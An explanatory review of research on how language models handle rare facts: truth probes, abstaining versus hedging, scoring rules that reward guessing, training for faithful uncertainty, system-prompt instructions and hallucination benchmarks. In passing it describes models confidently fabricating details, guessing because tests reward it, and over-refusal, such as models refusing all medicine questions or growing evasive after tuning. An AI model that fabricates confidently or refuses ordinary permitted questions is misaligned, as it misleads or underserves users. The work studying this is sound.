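A probe that chooses only between "true" and "false" has no label for statements the model has no information about. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, added a class called "neither" and tested it on 16 open models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. The statements were about where cities are, what medicines are used for and what words mean. For the "neither" class, they invented the names, as in "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate."

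Even when the existing two-class probes could abstain if the evidence did not clearly favour one label, they still often classified the invented statements confidently as true or false. A new probe did much better, including on subjects it had not been trained on. It used every token of a statement and had separate directions for true, false and neither. The true and false directions were not exact opposites, which suggests that the model represents "not true" and "false" differently. Strengthening the "true" direction also made correct completions more likely relative to random ones.

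The third class is promising for rare facts, because a model with no record of the schoolteacher's birthday should treat every date as "neither". But in this study, the statements the model could not judge were also the ones with unfamiliar names, so the probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad acknowledge that the invented statements need checking against more natural examples of missing knowledge. Their "true" and "false" labels have a related weakness. They give the example of "The city of Bissau is in Congo", which is false, but a model that has never read about Bissau has no basis for judging it.

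Training on a large amount of text about invented things can also weaken a model's ability to recognise other inventions. In *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) trained truth probes on ordinary facts and applied them to statements that various things exist. For Qwen3-14B, the probes gave these statements an average probability of 76% for real things and 45% for made-up things. The researchers then trained the model on documents set in an alternate reality, which mentioned invented companies and people. The gap shrank from 30 to about 10 percentage points, even though the documents did not mention the made-up things in the test. In the model's answers to direct questions about what was real, the gap fell from 87 to 31 points.

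### Matching for familiarity

To show that a probe detects more than familiarity, researchers need to test it on rare truths and fabrications about equally familiar subjects. Suppose two people each appear in three newspaper articles, but the articles give only one person's birthday. The model recalls that birthday and fabricates the other. If a probe can separate the answers for many such pairs, familiarity with the names can't explain the result. The researchers would also need to match the type of question and how common the answers are, because a model that is guessing tends to choose common answers. If they also matched the probability the model assigns to each answer, they could tell whether the probe adds anything to that simpler signal.

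No published study seems to have separated familiarity from truth for rare facts. Ferrando's known and unknown entities differ in how much the model has learned about them, so they probably differ in familiarity too. Orgad and colleagues compared answers to the same question, which keeps the subject constant, but they did not select their trivia questions for rarity. Cheang's comparison between correct answers and associated errors comes closest, since page views alone could not separate the two. However, the researchers did not deliberately match the subjects, and most subjects were popular.

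Such pairs are hard to find in real training data, but researchers could create them with biographies of invented people, like those Zucchet and colleagues used. The unfamiliar people in that experiment had no biographies. A new experiment could give everyone the same number of biographies but leave out the birthday for half the people. A probe that still separated recalled birthdays from fabricated ones would be detecting recall of the particular date, though not whether the date in the biography was correct.

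## Answering, hedging or abstaining when the model cannot tell

Suppose a model gives 12 March as the schoolteacher's birthday in six samples out of ten, and its developer knows from earlier tests that answers this consistent are right about 60% of the time. The model can state the date plainly, hedge, or abstain. Answering all such questions plainly would give four readers in ten a wrong date with no warning, while abstaining on all of them would deny six in ten a right date. A hedge ("I think it was 12 March, but I'm not sure") still gives those six the right date and warns the other four that theirs may be wrong. But readers then have to decide what to do with a doubtful date, often with no second source to check.

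### What abstaining costs

A model that declines its doubtful answers also loses some right ones, because confidence separates right answers from wrong ones imperfectly. Yona and colleagues measure this loss in a simulation. Their simulated model gets 25% of its answers wrong. Its confidence is well calibrated, closely following a published plot for a real model, and has an AUROC of 0.71. To reduce errors to 5% by declining its least confident answers, the model has to discard 52% of its right answers. With an AUROC of 0.85 it would discard about 28%, and the loss falls below 5% only when the AUROC reaches about 0.95.

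The figures are simulated, but the lower AUROCs are typical of real methods. Yona and colleagues took their range of 0.70 to 0.85 from a review in which semantic entropy averaged 0.79 over 30 combinations of model and task, and the best result for GPT-4 on medical questions was also 0.79. GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies, the task Yona and colleagues consider most like recalling rare facts. They know of no method that reaches 0.95 on questions that depend on knowledge. The probes that Cheang and colleagues trained came close to 0.95, but only in detecting unassociated errors.

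The 5% target seems to be a share of all the questions, including those the model declines. If we assume that the confidence scores of right and wrong answers follow two bell curves of equal width, this reading gives losses of 52% and 27% for the two lower AUROCs, which almost exactly match the published figures. If the target were instead a share of only the questions the model answers, the same assumption would give losses of about 94% and 46%. On the likelier reading, the simulated model answers 41 questions out of 100, 36 correctly and 5 incorrectly, so about one in eight of the answers it gives is still wrong.

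Rare facts make the trade much worse, because the model starts with more wrong answers than right ones. Suppose it would get 20 out of 100 obscure questions right if it answered them all, and its developer again allows 5 errors per 100 questions. The same bell curves give these results:

| AUROC | Right answers given, out of 20 | Right answers discarded | Share of given answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
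| 0.71 | 4 or 5 | 77% | 47% |
| 0.85 | 9 or 10 | 53% | 65% |
| 0.95 | about 16 | 21% | 76% |

With a typical signal, the model would abstain on three quarters of the rare facts it could have recalled, and about half of its remaining answers would be false.

A developer can always report fewer hallucinations by making a model decline more often. Yona and colleagues therefore ask researchers to publish the whole curve showing how many right answers a model keeps at each error rate. A method that makes the model better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones keeps more right answers at the same error rate, whereas a stricter threshold only moves the model along its old curve. They also want tests for side effects, since a model tuned to refuse obscure questions often becomes evasive about well-known subjects too, or less helpful with tasks such as coding. They observe that most leading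 models decline few questions and make more errors as a result.

### Why models learn to guess

Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' guessing to how tests are graded. Most tests that developers use to compare models give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a date with a 60% chance of being right earns 0.6 points on average, and even a blind guess at a birthday earns 1/365 of a point. Developers who train or select models by these scores will therefore favour those that guess.

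OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* illustrates the effect with two of the company's models from 2025. On a set of short factual questions, o4-mini abstained on 1%, answered 24% correctly and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini abstained on 52%, answered 22% correctly and got 26% wrong. A leaderboard that counts only right answers would rank o4-mini two points ahead, although it made almost three times as many errors.

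As a remedy, Kalai and colleagues propose to state a confidence target t in the instructions for each question. The test tells the model to answer only if it is more than t confident, because a wrong answer costs t/(1 − t) points, while a right one earns 1 point and "I don't know" earns 0. If the model's chance of being right is p, the average score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) = (p − t)/(1 − t)

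This is positive only when p is greater than t, so the model gains by answering above the target and by abstaining below it. With t = 0.75, a wrong answer costs 0.75/0.25, or 3 points. The table gives the average score for answering at three levels of confidence:

| Target (t) | Cost of a wrong answer | 30% chance of being right | 60% chance | 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | −0.4 | +0.2 | +0.9 |
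| 0.75 | 3 | −1.8 | −0.6 | +0.8 |
| 0.90 | 9 | −6.0 | −3.0 | +0.5 |

A model that gives 12 March with a 60% chance of being right should answer when the confidence target is 0.50 and abstain when it is 0.75. Kalai and colleagues want the target written into the question because a model has no information about how serious an error would be unless the question supplies it. They also want this change made to the mainstream tests, because they think adding a few more hallucination tests would achieve little if the scores that developers compete on still rewarded guessing.

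With a penalty of 1 point per wrong answer, o4-mini would score −51 points per 100 questions and GPT-5-thinking-mini would score −4. With a penalty of 3, they would score −201 and −56. A program that declined every question would score zero, higher than either model. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody had told either model about a penalty.

New grading would give developers a reason to use whatever signal a model has, but it would not improve that signal. A model with an AUROC of 0.71 and a target of 0.75 would still discard many rare facts. The new grading also needs an accurate answer key. If the tester took the schoolteacher's birthday from the misprinted obituary, the test would reward a model that repeated the misprint and penalize one that gave the real date.

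The scheme also gives no credit for a hedge, so "Probably 12 March" earns or loses as much as "12 March". To reward honest doubt, a grader can have the model state a probability c that its answer is right and score it with the Brier score, which is (1 − c)² for a right answer and c² for a wrong one. Lower scores are better. If the true chance is 60%, stating 60% averages 0.24, stating 50% averages 0.25, and stating 100% averages 0.40. Stating the true chance always gives the best average, and some training methods have used this score directly as a reward.

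### Hedges that match the model's own consistency

Yona and colleagues argue that the choice between answering and abstaining is too narrow. They use "hallucination" only for confident errors, meaning wrong statements without suitable qualification. Under this definition, the answer "I think it was 12 March, but I'm not sure" is not a hallucination even if the date is wrong.

A model could satisfy such a rule by hedging every answer, so they add a condition called faithful uncertainty. The doubt a model expresses must match its intrinsic uncertainty, which is how likely it is to contradict itself if asked again. The model should say "I am confident" when it would probably give the same answer next time, and "I'm not sure" when it might well give a different one. A model that attaches the same disclaimer to every answer fails this test, even if the disclaimer is accurate on average.

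Their argument for the proposal is that a developer can check whether a model's hedges are faithful. Faithful hedges match the model's own behaviour, which the developer can measure by sampling. If a model gives someone's birthday as 12 March six times and as other dates four times, the developer can see that without consulting the register of births. True statements have to match the outside world, and for a rare fact the weights may not contain the information needed. The model can still hedge faithfully in those cases.

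Hedging also avoids the losses in the simulation. If a model has 60% confidence in each of 100 answers and is well calibrated, abstaining loses 60 right answers to prevent 40 wrong ones, while hedging keeps the 60 and marks all 100 as doubtful. Hedging also lets readers apply their own thresholds, whereas abstaining makes that decision for them. Someone writing a birthday card to the teacher's widower might reasonably act on a 60% chance, but a genealogist would not.

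The schoolteacher example shows where the proposal works and where it doesn't. If the model has firmly retained the right date, it gives 12 March in all ten samples and should state it plainly. If it has partly retained the date and gives it three times in ten, a faithful hedge keeps a true fact that a strict filter would have removed. If it is guessing and gives ten different dates, it should say that it doesn't know. A hedged guess would also satisfy the definition, but it would be less useful because it has only about one chance in 365 of being right.

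Errors that stay the same across samples are a problem. A model that has learned the misprint will give 21 March in ten samples out of ten, so to be faithful it must state that date with full confidence. The same is true of a stable fabrication, and the persistent errors that Huang and colleagues found suggest that such cases are not rare. Yona and colleagues acknowledge the problem, calling these cases "honest mistakes" and saying that only more knowledge can fix them.

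A hedge that faithfully expresses a model's confidence reflects how consistently the model gives an answer, not necessarily how likely the answer is to be true. An answer the model would give six times out of ten is 60% likely to be true only if the model's consistency is calibrated against the truth, and Yona and colleagues cite growing evidence that post-training makes models overconfident. A reader who reads the hedge as the probability of truth will sometimes trust a misprint more because the model repeats it consistently.

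### Objections to hedging

Yona and colleagues argue that better hedging won't distract developers from teaching models more facts, because developers already have strong reasons to make models knowledgeable and the two efforts support each other. This seems right for rare facts, since any model, however large, will have read some of them once and not retained them.

Others think the search for an internal signal of truth should come first, because a good enough probe would make hedges mostly unnecessary. Yona and colleagues think the search is worthwhile but doubt that a single representation of truth covers all obscure facts. The disagreement matters most for ordinary fabrications, where a stronger signal would let a model abstain while withholding fewer correct answers.

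The commercial objection is that users prefer decisive answers and may take constant hedging for incompetence. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust* replies that a model can hedge only the claims it doubts. It can write a biography in a normal tone and flag one doubtful date, and fiction needs no hedges. For the teacher's birthday, the hedge adds a few words to the answer. But a person who asks only about obscure subjects would see hedges on nearly every answer, and might stop reading them unless their strength varied noticeably between answers.

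How readers interpret a hedge matters as much as whether it is faithful. Yona and colleagues argue, citing Kim and colleagues (2024) and Zhou and colleagues (2024), that hedging when unsure makes a model more trustworthy. They add that users would also have to learn to expect uncertainty from models and interpret it properly. This is harder with words than with numbers, because one reader may take "probably" to mean 55% and another 90%. Even a model that chooses its words carefully could leave the two with very different beliefs about the same birthday.

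Yona and colleagues compare a good model to a doctor, whom we trust because she tells us which diagnoses she is certain of and which are only hypotheses. The comparison is weaker for rare facts, because a doctor's hypothesis normally leads to a test that settles it, while a reader may have no way to check a model's guess about an obscure birthday.

A hedge can also get lost. If someone copies a wrong date from a chat onto a family-history page and leaves out "I'm not sure", the hedged guess becomes an error in a source. If the model had abstained, there would have been no date to copy. This is a reason to abstain when confidence is very low, even though the new definition of hallucination doesn't count a hedged guess as one.

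### Training models to express doubt

The most direct way to teach a model to hedge is to train it on examples of hedging, but the right example depends on what the model knows. Suppose a training example answers a question about the schoolteacher with "I don't know". If the model does know the date, it learns to deny knowledge it has. If the example gives the date and the model doesn't know it, the model learns to sound sure of things it cannot recall. Each round of training changes what the model knows, so a fixed set of examples goes out of date. Yona and colleagues call this the bootstrapping paradox, since base models rarely express doubt on their own and need some examples to learn how.

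Researchers have tried to get models to express their uncertainty faithfully by prompting them to reflect on their confidence, fine-tuning them on hedged sentences, and adjusting their activations. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, report that prompting reduced accuracy, fine-tuning on simple templates produced repetitive sentences, and adjusting activations requires access to the model's weights.

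The researchers' own method uses reinforcement learning, in which a developer scores a model's responses and training makes the better ones more likely. The scores are recalculated from the model's current behavior, so they don't go out of date as fixed examples do. For each training question, the model writes several responses and puts a confidence number after each sentence. The researchers estimate the model's intrinsic confidence from how well its sampled responses agree, and reward numbers close to that estimate. They also reward correct answers, the right format, and confidence that matches how often the model is right. The further a response's reward is above the average for the same question, the more training increases its likelihood.

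What is new is an extra reward for self-knowledge. After writing a response, the model predicts what share of its confidence numbers are faithful. If the actual share is F and the prediction is P, the accuracy of this judgment is

Z = 1 − (P − F)²

For responses whose faithfulness is above average, the researchers multiply the faithfulness part of the training signal by 1 + Z. Suppose three out of four sentences have faithful numbers, so F is 0.75. A model that predicts 0.75 gets the full multiplier of 2. A model that predicts 0.25 is badly wrong, but its Z is still 0.75, so its multiplier is 1.75. Because Z squares the difference between predicted and actual faithfulness, moderate misjudgments reduce the multiplier only slightly, and the incentive to predict accurately is fairly weak. Responses with below-average faithfulness get no multiplier, so the model can't make up for bad confidence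 numbers by correctly predicting that they are bad.

Liu and colleagues also use the model's self-assessment to choose training questions. The model rates how well its hedges match its confidence on each candidate question, and they take half of the training set from the highest-rated questions and half from the lowest-rated. This worked better than choosing only questions the model handled poorly.

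In a separate stage, another language model turns the scores into words. It receives the original response, a list of hedges suited to each sentence's score, and details such as the intended audience. Developers can change the style of the hedges without repeating the expensive training.

Liu and colleagues trained on a single dataset and tested several models on ten tasks. They report the best faithful calibration to date, with no loss of accuracy. The metacognitive reward's largest improvement over standard reinforcement learning was 63%. Human evaluators judged the rewritten hedges on variety, naturalness, helpfulness and fit to the context, and preferred them to those of the strongest competing method 96% of the time on average. These ratings don't measure whether readers came to rely more on right answers and less on wrong ones.

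When a model makes a stable error, the rewards in this method conflict. A model that always says 21 March earns the faithfulness reward by claiming near certainty, but loses the rewards for being correct and for matching its stated confidence to its actual accuracy. Losing those rewards could teach it some caution about similar questions, but only if the answer key used in training has the right date. If the key came from the obituary, all of the rewards would favour stating the misprinted date confidently.

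It is also hard to know what a model has learned when its hedges improve. Yona and colleagues warn that it may learn a simple rule, such as hedging whenever a question contains a rare name, without using any information about its own state. That rule would score well on a test that mixed famous and obscure subjects but fail on one with only obscure subjects. One check is whether a second model, given only the questions, can predict the first model's confidence equally well. If it can, the first model may be responding only to features of the questions.

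Yona and colleagues cite work on confessions at OpenAI by Joglekar and colleagues (2025), in which a model reports its failures after it has answered. Missing internal information may explain why confessions did not extend to hallucinations, but a simpler reason also contributes. When a model ignores an instruction, the conversation contains both the instruction and the response, so the model can compare them. Nothing in the conversation shows that a birthday was fabricated, and whatever led the model to produce "12 March" will also make it more likely to judge the date correct.

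Reasoning before answering can recover facts that a model cannot recall directly, but it seems to make models worse at abstaining. Yona and colleagues cite AbstentionBench (Kirichenko and colleagues, 2025), which tests whether models decline questions they should not answer, as evidence that extended reasoning makes models less likely to decline. Another study they cite found that reasoning widened the gap in performance between answerable and unanswerable questions. Yona and colleagues suggest that training rewards models for following a line of reasoning to its end, so a model that has reasoned at length gives an answer, and the reasoning serves to justify it.

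Unlike an unanswerable question, a question about a rare fact has a correct answer. The schoolteacher did have a birthday, and a model that reasons for longer may recall it, so some loss of abstention on such questions would be worth accepting. Yona and colleagues also cite two studies in which reasoning models expressed their confidence significantly better than other models, even though reasoning models hallucinate more. A model can apparently become better at expressing its confidence while becoming less likely to answer "I don't know". Someone asking a reasoning model about an obscure person may therefore benefit from asking how confident it is instead of waiting for it to decline.

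### What developers tell their models to do

Developers can also instruct a model to express doubt, commonly in the system prompt, a text that the developer inserts before every conversation. Anthropic publishes the system prompts for its Claude apps. These prompts do not apply to customers who use the models through its programming interface. The earliest published versions appeared in August 2024 and are all dated 12 July 2024 (Willison, 2024).

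Several of these prompts dealt with rare facts in so many words. The one for Claude Sonnet 3.5 covered questions about a very obscure person, object or topic, which Anthropic defined as information "unlikely to be found more than once or twice on the internet". In those cases Claude was to end its response with a reminder that it might hallucinate. The text refers to a version of the model released in October 2024, and Anthropic's *System-Prompts für Claude Sonnet 3.5* (2024), the German edition of the page, has a version of the prompt dated 22 November 2024. (The prompts are in English in every edition.)

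The condition for the warning changed between models. In Anthropic's *Claude Opus 3 系统提示*, the Chinese edition of that model's page, the warning applied when the response contained a lot of precise information about something obscure, so "I don't know" would not have triggered it. For Sonnet 3.5, an obscure question was enough. The prompt for Sonnet 3.7, released in February 2025, added very recent events and research, and told Claude to recommend that people double-check the information.

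Anthropic moved its models from hedging to abstaining on references. It let Sonnet 3.5 cite books and papers as long as the model warned that it might have hallucinated them. It told Sonnet 3.7 to avoid naming particular works on niche topics and to explain that it couldn't provide them without a search tool or database. The stricter rule is reasonable because a reader who wants real titles is better off using a catalogue.

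The prompts for Claude Sonnet 4, Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 don't include the warning about obscure topics. Their instructions about the limits of Claude's knowledge mostly concern events after its training data ends. For instance, Sonnet 4.5 is instructed to search the web for such events, and Haiku 4.5 is instructed to tell users that they can turn on search. Better post-training may have made the old warning seem unnecessary, or Anthropic may have expected search to handle obscure questions too.

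Anthropic's *Prompt sistem Claude Opus 5* (2026), in a version dated 9 November 2026, gives a more general instruction. If Claude is not certain that something it recalls is true and relevant, it should say so and suggest turning on web search. The same prompt tells Claude to keep disclaimers brief and devote most of the response to the main answer. Willison (2026), in *Claude’s new system prompt really doesn’t want to reproduce song lyrics*, found that the request for brevity was added between the prompts for Claude Fable 5 and Fable 5.1. He also points out that important parts of the full prompt remain unpublished. When he questioned Fable 5.1, it listed guidelines for web search and citation among the unpublished parts, so there may be further instructions about doubtful facts that outsiders cannot read.

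OpenAI's stated policy is similar. *Why language models hallucinate* refers to the company's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, which states that expressing uncertainty or asking for clarification is better than giving confident information that may be wrong. Asking for clarification helps when a name could belong to two people, but not in the schoolteacher's case, because the question is already clear and the model either has the date or doesn't. Anthropic's advice to search is more practical there, if the obituary is still online.

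The old and new Claude instructions fail on different answers. The warning in the Sonnet 3.5 prompt depended on the topic, so it would have accompanied any date for the schoolteacher, whether recalled, fabricated or misprinted. It therefore covered the misprint, but it could not help a reader choose between two obscure answers, and it is close to the rule about rare names that Yona and colleagues regard as a poor substitute for sensing uncertainty. The Opus 5 instruction depends on whether Claude is certain of what it recalls. It can separate a scattered guess from a firm memory, but it gives Claude no reason to warn the reader when the firm memory is of a misprint.

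A better hedge would give the reason for the doubt, which Yona and colleagues list as an open problem. A reader should respond differently to "I don't recall her birthday" than to "I recall 21 March, but a date like this probably comes from a single local source". To give the second answer, a model would need only the common knowledge that private people's birthdays are seldom printed more than once or twice.

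## Tests built from obscure real things and invented ones

To find out how a model handles rare facts, a tester needs questions whose answers are certain even though few sources give them. The tester can pick an obscure fact, such as the schoolteacher's birthday, and check the model's answer against a reliable document, such as the register of births. The tester can also invent a schoolteacher, in which case any birthday the model gives is a fabrication and there is no need to look anything up.

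Testers can no longer measure much by asking about well-documented subjects. *HALLUHARD* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) cites OpenAI's GPT-5 system card of August 2025 for a hallucination rate of about 1% without web search on LongFact, a test in which models write at length about subjects that the web covers extensively.

### Obscure facts with a document behind them

PopQA, which Mallen and colleagues published in 2023, drew its questions from Wikidata, a public database of facts, and rated each subject's popularity by the number of views of its Wikipedia page. This made it easy to collect thousands of questions at different levels of fame. But page views don't measure how often a fact appears in the documents a model learns from. A town councillor may be named in the minutes of a hundred meetings and have a page that hardly anyone reads, while a new film's page can get a million views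 even though its facts appear almost nowhere else.

For the real questions in HalluLens, Bang and colleagues used a page's position in the network of links between Wikipedia pages as a proxy for how often its content appears in training data. They sorted pages into ten levels of difficulty, drew 500 from each, and had a language model write one question from a section of each page. They write new questions for every evaluation, so the questions cannot leak into training data beforehand. In a sample they checked, 97.2% of the automatically written answers were correct. But they took the pages from a collection of about 45,000 articles marked as good quality, so even the hardest level covers subjects with a decent encyclopedia article, unlike the schoolteacher, who has only an obituary.

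OpenAI's SimpleQA (2024) uses carefully selected hard questions instead of relying on a popularity count. Each question has one short answer that should not change over time. Fan and colleagues estimate the benchmark's error rate at about 3%. In 2025, Google researchers published SimpleQA Verified, a set of 1,000 of these questions chosen to remove wrong answers and repetition.

Errors of this kind make up a larger share of a test when the tester keeps only the hard questions. Suppose a tester starts with 1,000 questions, 10 of which have a wrong answer in the key, and keeps only those that a good model gets wrong. If the model correctly answers 90% of the 990 sound questions, 99 of them remain. The 10 faulty ones also remain, unless the model has learned the same mistakes, so their share rises from 1% to 9%. With rare facts, the tester may have no second document to check the key against.

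### How AA-Omniscience scores a model

In *AA-Omniscience*, Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) at Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, assembled 6,000 questions from authoritative academic and industry sources. The questions cover 42 topics in six domains, including law, health and software engineering. Models answer them without any tools.

The main result is a net score from −100 to 100. Right answers raise it, wrong answers lower it and refusals leave it unchanged. A model with as many right answers as wrong ones scores zero, so the score works like a penalty of one point per error, which corresponds to a confidence target of 50%. In November 2025, only 4 of the 40 models tested scored above zero, with Gemini 3 Pro in the lead at 13, according to The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*.

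Scores have since risen substantially. Artificial Analysis' results page for a revised version from October 2026, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, lists Google's Gemini 4 Carbon first with 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The two versions are not directly comparable, because the revision dropped questions that had become too easy. This lowered most models' scores, so the rise from 13 to 54 probably understates the improvement.

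Fable 5.1 has the highest accuracy, 68%, but ranks third on the net score. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, we can calculate the remaining figures for Carbon and Fable from the published ones. The table counts partly right answers as refusals, and its columns may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| | Gemini 4 Carbon | Claude Fable 5.1 |
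|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 59% | 68% |
| Wrong answers | 5% | 22% |
| Declined or partly right | 37% | 10% |
| Net score | 54 | 46 |
| Wrong answers as a share of questions not answered correctly | 11% | 69% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 7% | 24% |

Fable answers more questions correctly than Carbon but also makes nearly five times as many errors, so which model is better depends on the penalty for errors. If only right answers count, Fable leads by about nine points. If each wrong answer loses three points, as it would with a confidence target of 75%, Carbon scores about 45 and Fable about 2.

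The last two rows of the table are both called hallucination rates. Artificial Analysis uses the upper one, which shows how often a model answers wrongly when it doesn't have the right answer. Bang and colleagues use the lower one. Fable's rate is 69% or 24% depending on the definition, so a hallucination rate means little without knowing its denominator.

A model's hallucination rate on the upper measure can also rise when it learns more facts, even if it makes no more errors. Suppose two models each give 20 wrong answers to 100 questions, but the first gives 40 right answers and the second gives 60. The first model was wrong on 20 of the 60 questions it didn't answer correctly, a rate of 33%, and the second on 20 of 40, a rate of 50%.

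A model may have a very low rate just because it often declines to answer. On an earlier edition of Artificial Analysis's results page, MiniCPM5-1B, which has about a billion parameters, had the lowest rate, at 1%. Gemini 4 Argon now has the lowest, at 4%, but it is not among the top three on the net score. With so few errors, it could miss the top three only by getting fewer than half of the questions right.

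Artificial Analysis also includes these results in its general index of model intelligence. Its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy a weight of 10% and the avoidance of hallucination, measured as one minus the hallucination rate, 5%. For a model with 50% accuracy and a 20% hallucination rate, a guess raises the expected score only if it has more than about a 56% chance of being right. Kalai and colleagues wanted mainstream rankings to stop rewarding blind guesses. This part of the index does that, but it makes up only 15% of the total.

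The methodology page lists 3,000 questions for the new version, half as many as before. If Artificial Analysis simply removed the easier half, the share of questions with a wrong answer in the key could at most have doubled. Leaked questions seem to be a smaller concern. Across 86 models, scores averaged 0.2 points lower on the public questions than on the private ones, whereas leakage would have raised the public scores.

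### Names with nothing behind them

Testers who ask about invented subjects don't need an answer key, but they must make sure that the subjects don't exist. Bang and colleagues made up names in two ways. They swapped words among the names of real animals, plants, bacteria and medicines, producing species names such as "Penapis lusitanica", and kept only the names that weren't in the original database. They also had language models brainstorm names for businesses, events and products. Models often recognised their own inventions as fictional, so the researchers had two models propose names and a third combine them. They then used a web search to check that nothing by that name existed.

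A model accepted a name if it gave information about the thing as if it were real. All 13 models accepted a larger share of the swapped names than of the brainstormed ones. (The paper's commentary has this reversed, but its table of results is clear.) GPT-4o accepted 66% of the swapped names and 19% of the brainstormed ones. One reason may be that a swapped name contains real parts. A model with information about the genus can infer something about the supposed species, and its answer may even be a reasonable description of the genus.

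Some scores also have little to do with recognising invented names. Gemma models did well on made-up medicines because they refuse to give information about any medicine, real or not. A Claude model described a non-existent plant as a flowering species from Mexico, then added that this was all it could confidently provide. The test counts that answer as acceptance despite the caveat. The database also has only about 145,000 records, while biologists have described well over a million species, so a swapped name could occasionally belong to a real one.

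Software packages are easier to check, because a public registry lists every package published through it. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) asked 17 open models for code that used invented packages or features, or that was impossible for other reasons. One request named "dotenv-vault-lite", which was not in the registry for JavaScript packages. Sixteen of the 17 models made things up in response, including DeepSeek-V3.2, which supplied installation instructions, a list of options and a security tip. Models caught misspelled names of real packages 86% of the time, but fabricated details for correctly spelled fictional ones 94% of the time.

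Invented package names may not stay fictional. Attackers can register names that models tend to invent, so that a developer who follows the model's instructions installs the attacker's code. A tester therefore has to check the registry again before each use of the test, because an answer that used to be correct could now be wrong.

For *PHANTOMBENCH*, Jung and Gonen (2026) generated far more invented names, 62,411 in all. About 37,000 are technical terms from medicine, science and law. To make them, a program replaced half of the words in a real term with other words or with blends. For instance, it joined parts of "enteric" and "macromolecule" into "entermolecule" and turned "nuclear chemistry" into "entermolecule chemistry". The rest are names of events, places and creative works. For these, the program combined a common pattern, such as "Methods in", with a rarer phrase from the same category,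 such as "Intelligent Human".

The program then searched for each name in Dolma, a public collection of web pages, books, code and academic papers with more than 2.3 trillion tokens. It discarded any name that appeared even once in any of four capitalisation styles. Jung and Gonen acknowledge that some of the remaining names may still refer to real things. Dolma ends in 2023 and is incomplete, so the schoolteacher's name could pass this filter if her local newspaper were missing.

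The filter also matches exact words, so a name can be new even when its meaning is clear. One invented term is "levamisole dermatitis". Levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions, and dermatitis is skin inflammation. A model that explains the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole has made a sensible inference, but PhantomBench counts any information about an invented term as a hallucination.

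### Questions that take existence for granted

Jung and Gonen tested 21 models, six of them on the full set of names. Those six, all open models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, failed to abstain an average of 16.2% of the time when asked whether the thing existed and 33.4% of the time when asked what the name meant. Their overall failure rates ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B.

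Jung and Gonen conclude that models are more likely to fabricate when a question presumes that the thing exists. The effect is large for some models. On a sample of technical terms, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 3% as real when asked whether they existed and 35% when asked what they meant. The rate for OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, set to reason only briefly, rose from 4% when asked about existence to 73% when asked where the thing was discovered or took place.

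But presumption cannot be the whole explanation, because a question about a date presumes existence as much as a question about meaning does. Llama 3.1 8B failed to abstain on 14% of the technical terms when asked if they existed, 26% when asked what they meant, and only 1% when asked for a date. Jung and Gonen suggest that questions with a wider range of plausible answers lead to more fabrication. A model can also build a meaning, but not a date, from the words of a term such as levamisole dermatitis. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed to abstain on about 29% of the names of events, places and works, both when asked if they existed and when asked what they meant.

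This suggests asking a model whether it has heard of an obscure person before asking about her. The answer is only modest evidence, though, and even a refusal may contain errors. Jung and Gonen read 64 responses in which models had abstained and found false or invented statements about related subjects in 17% of them.

Larger models are not consistently better at rejecting invented names. In HalluLens, Llama models with 70 billion parameters accepted more of these names than the 8-billion version did, and the same was generally true in PhantomBench. But in HalluLens the largest Llama, with 405 billion parameters, accepted the fewest of all.

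### Invented names as a stand-in for rare ones

Invented names are useful for studying rare facts only if models treat them like rare real names. To check this, Jung and Gonen collected rare real names, with no more than 15 matches in Dolma, and common ones, with at least 500. They measured how often models abstained on invented, rare and common names across 64 combinations of eight models, four question types and two sets of names. Abstention rates for invented names had a correlation of 0.755 with those for rare names, but only 0.322 with those for common ones.

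Squaring these correlations gives the share of variation the two rates have in common, about 57% for rare names and 10% for common ones. The 64 combinations are not independent, because each model supplies eight of them. If a few models tend not to answer questions about anything unfamiliar, that alone would produce much of the correlation. Models also abstain less on common names, so there may have been less variation to detect.

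Fan and colleagues seem to have found the opposite. In addition to their main benchmark, they ran a controlled experiment with 350 short questions. For artworks and research papers, they wrote questions about 50 fabricated items and 50 niche ones in each field. The niche artworks were by lesser-known artists and had been shown in local galleries, and the niche papers had fewer than 50 citations. Questions about real and fabricated items used the same templates, such as one asking who wrote a given paper. The other 150 questions, on geography, history and science, had no such matching groups. For both artworks and papers, models were more likely to abstain on the fabricated items and had more trouble with the niche ones.

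Their explanation is that a niche item has left some traces in the training data and a fabricated one has not. The traces are too weak for the model to recall the answer, but strong enough to prompt a guess. This fits Anthropic's finding that a familiar name can suppress a refusal in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Bang and colleagues report related results on invented businesses and events set in places of low, middling and high fame, but their account is contradictory. They say models fabricate least for places of middling fame, then explain why models fabricate most there.

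The findings of Jung and Gonen are compatible with those of Fan and colleagues, because a correlation depends on whether two rates move together, not on whether they are equal. Suppose four models abstain at these rates:

| | Invented names | Rare real names |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 95% | 65% |
| Model 2 | 75% | 45% |
| Model 3 | 55% | 25% |
| Model 4 | 35% | 5% |

The correlation is 1.0, yet every model abstains 30 percentage points less often on rare names than on invented ones. A test with invented names would rank these four models correctly, but a developer who relied on it would expect Model 1 to answer 5% of questions about obscure people when it answers 35%. Some of those extra answers could be correct, so errors may rise by less than 30 points.

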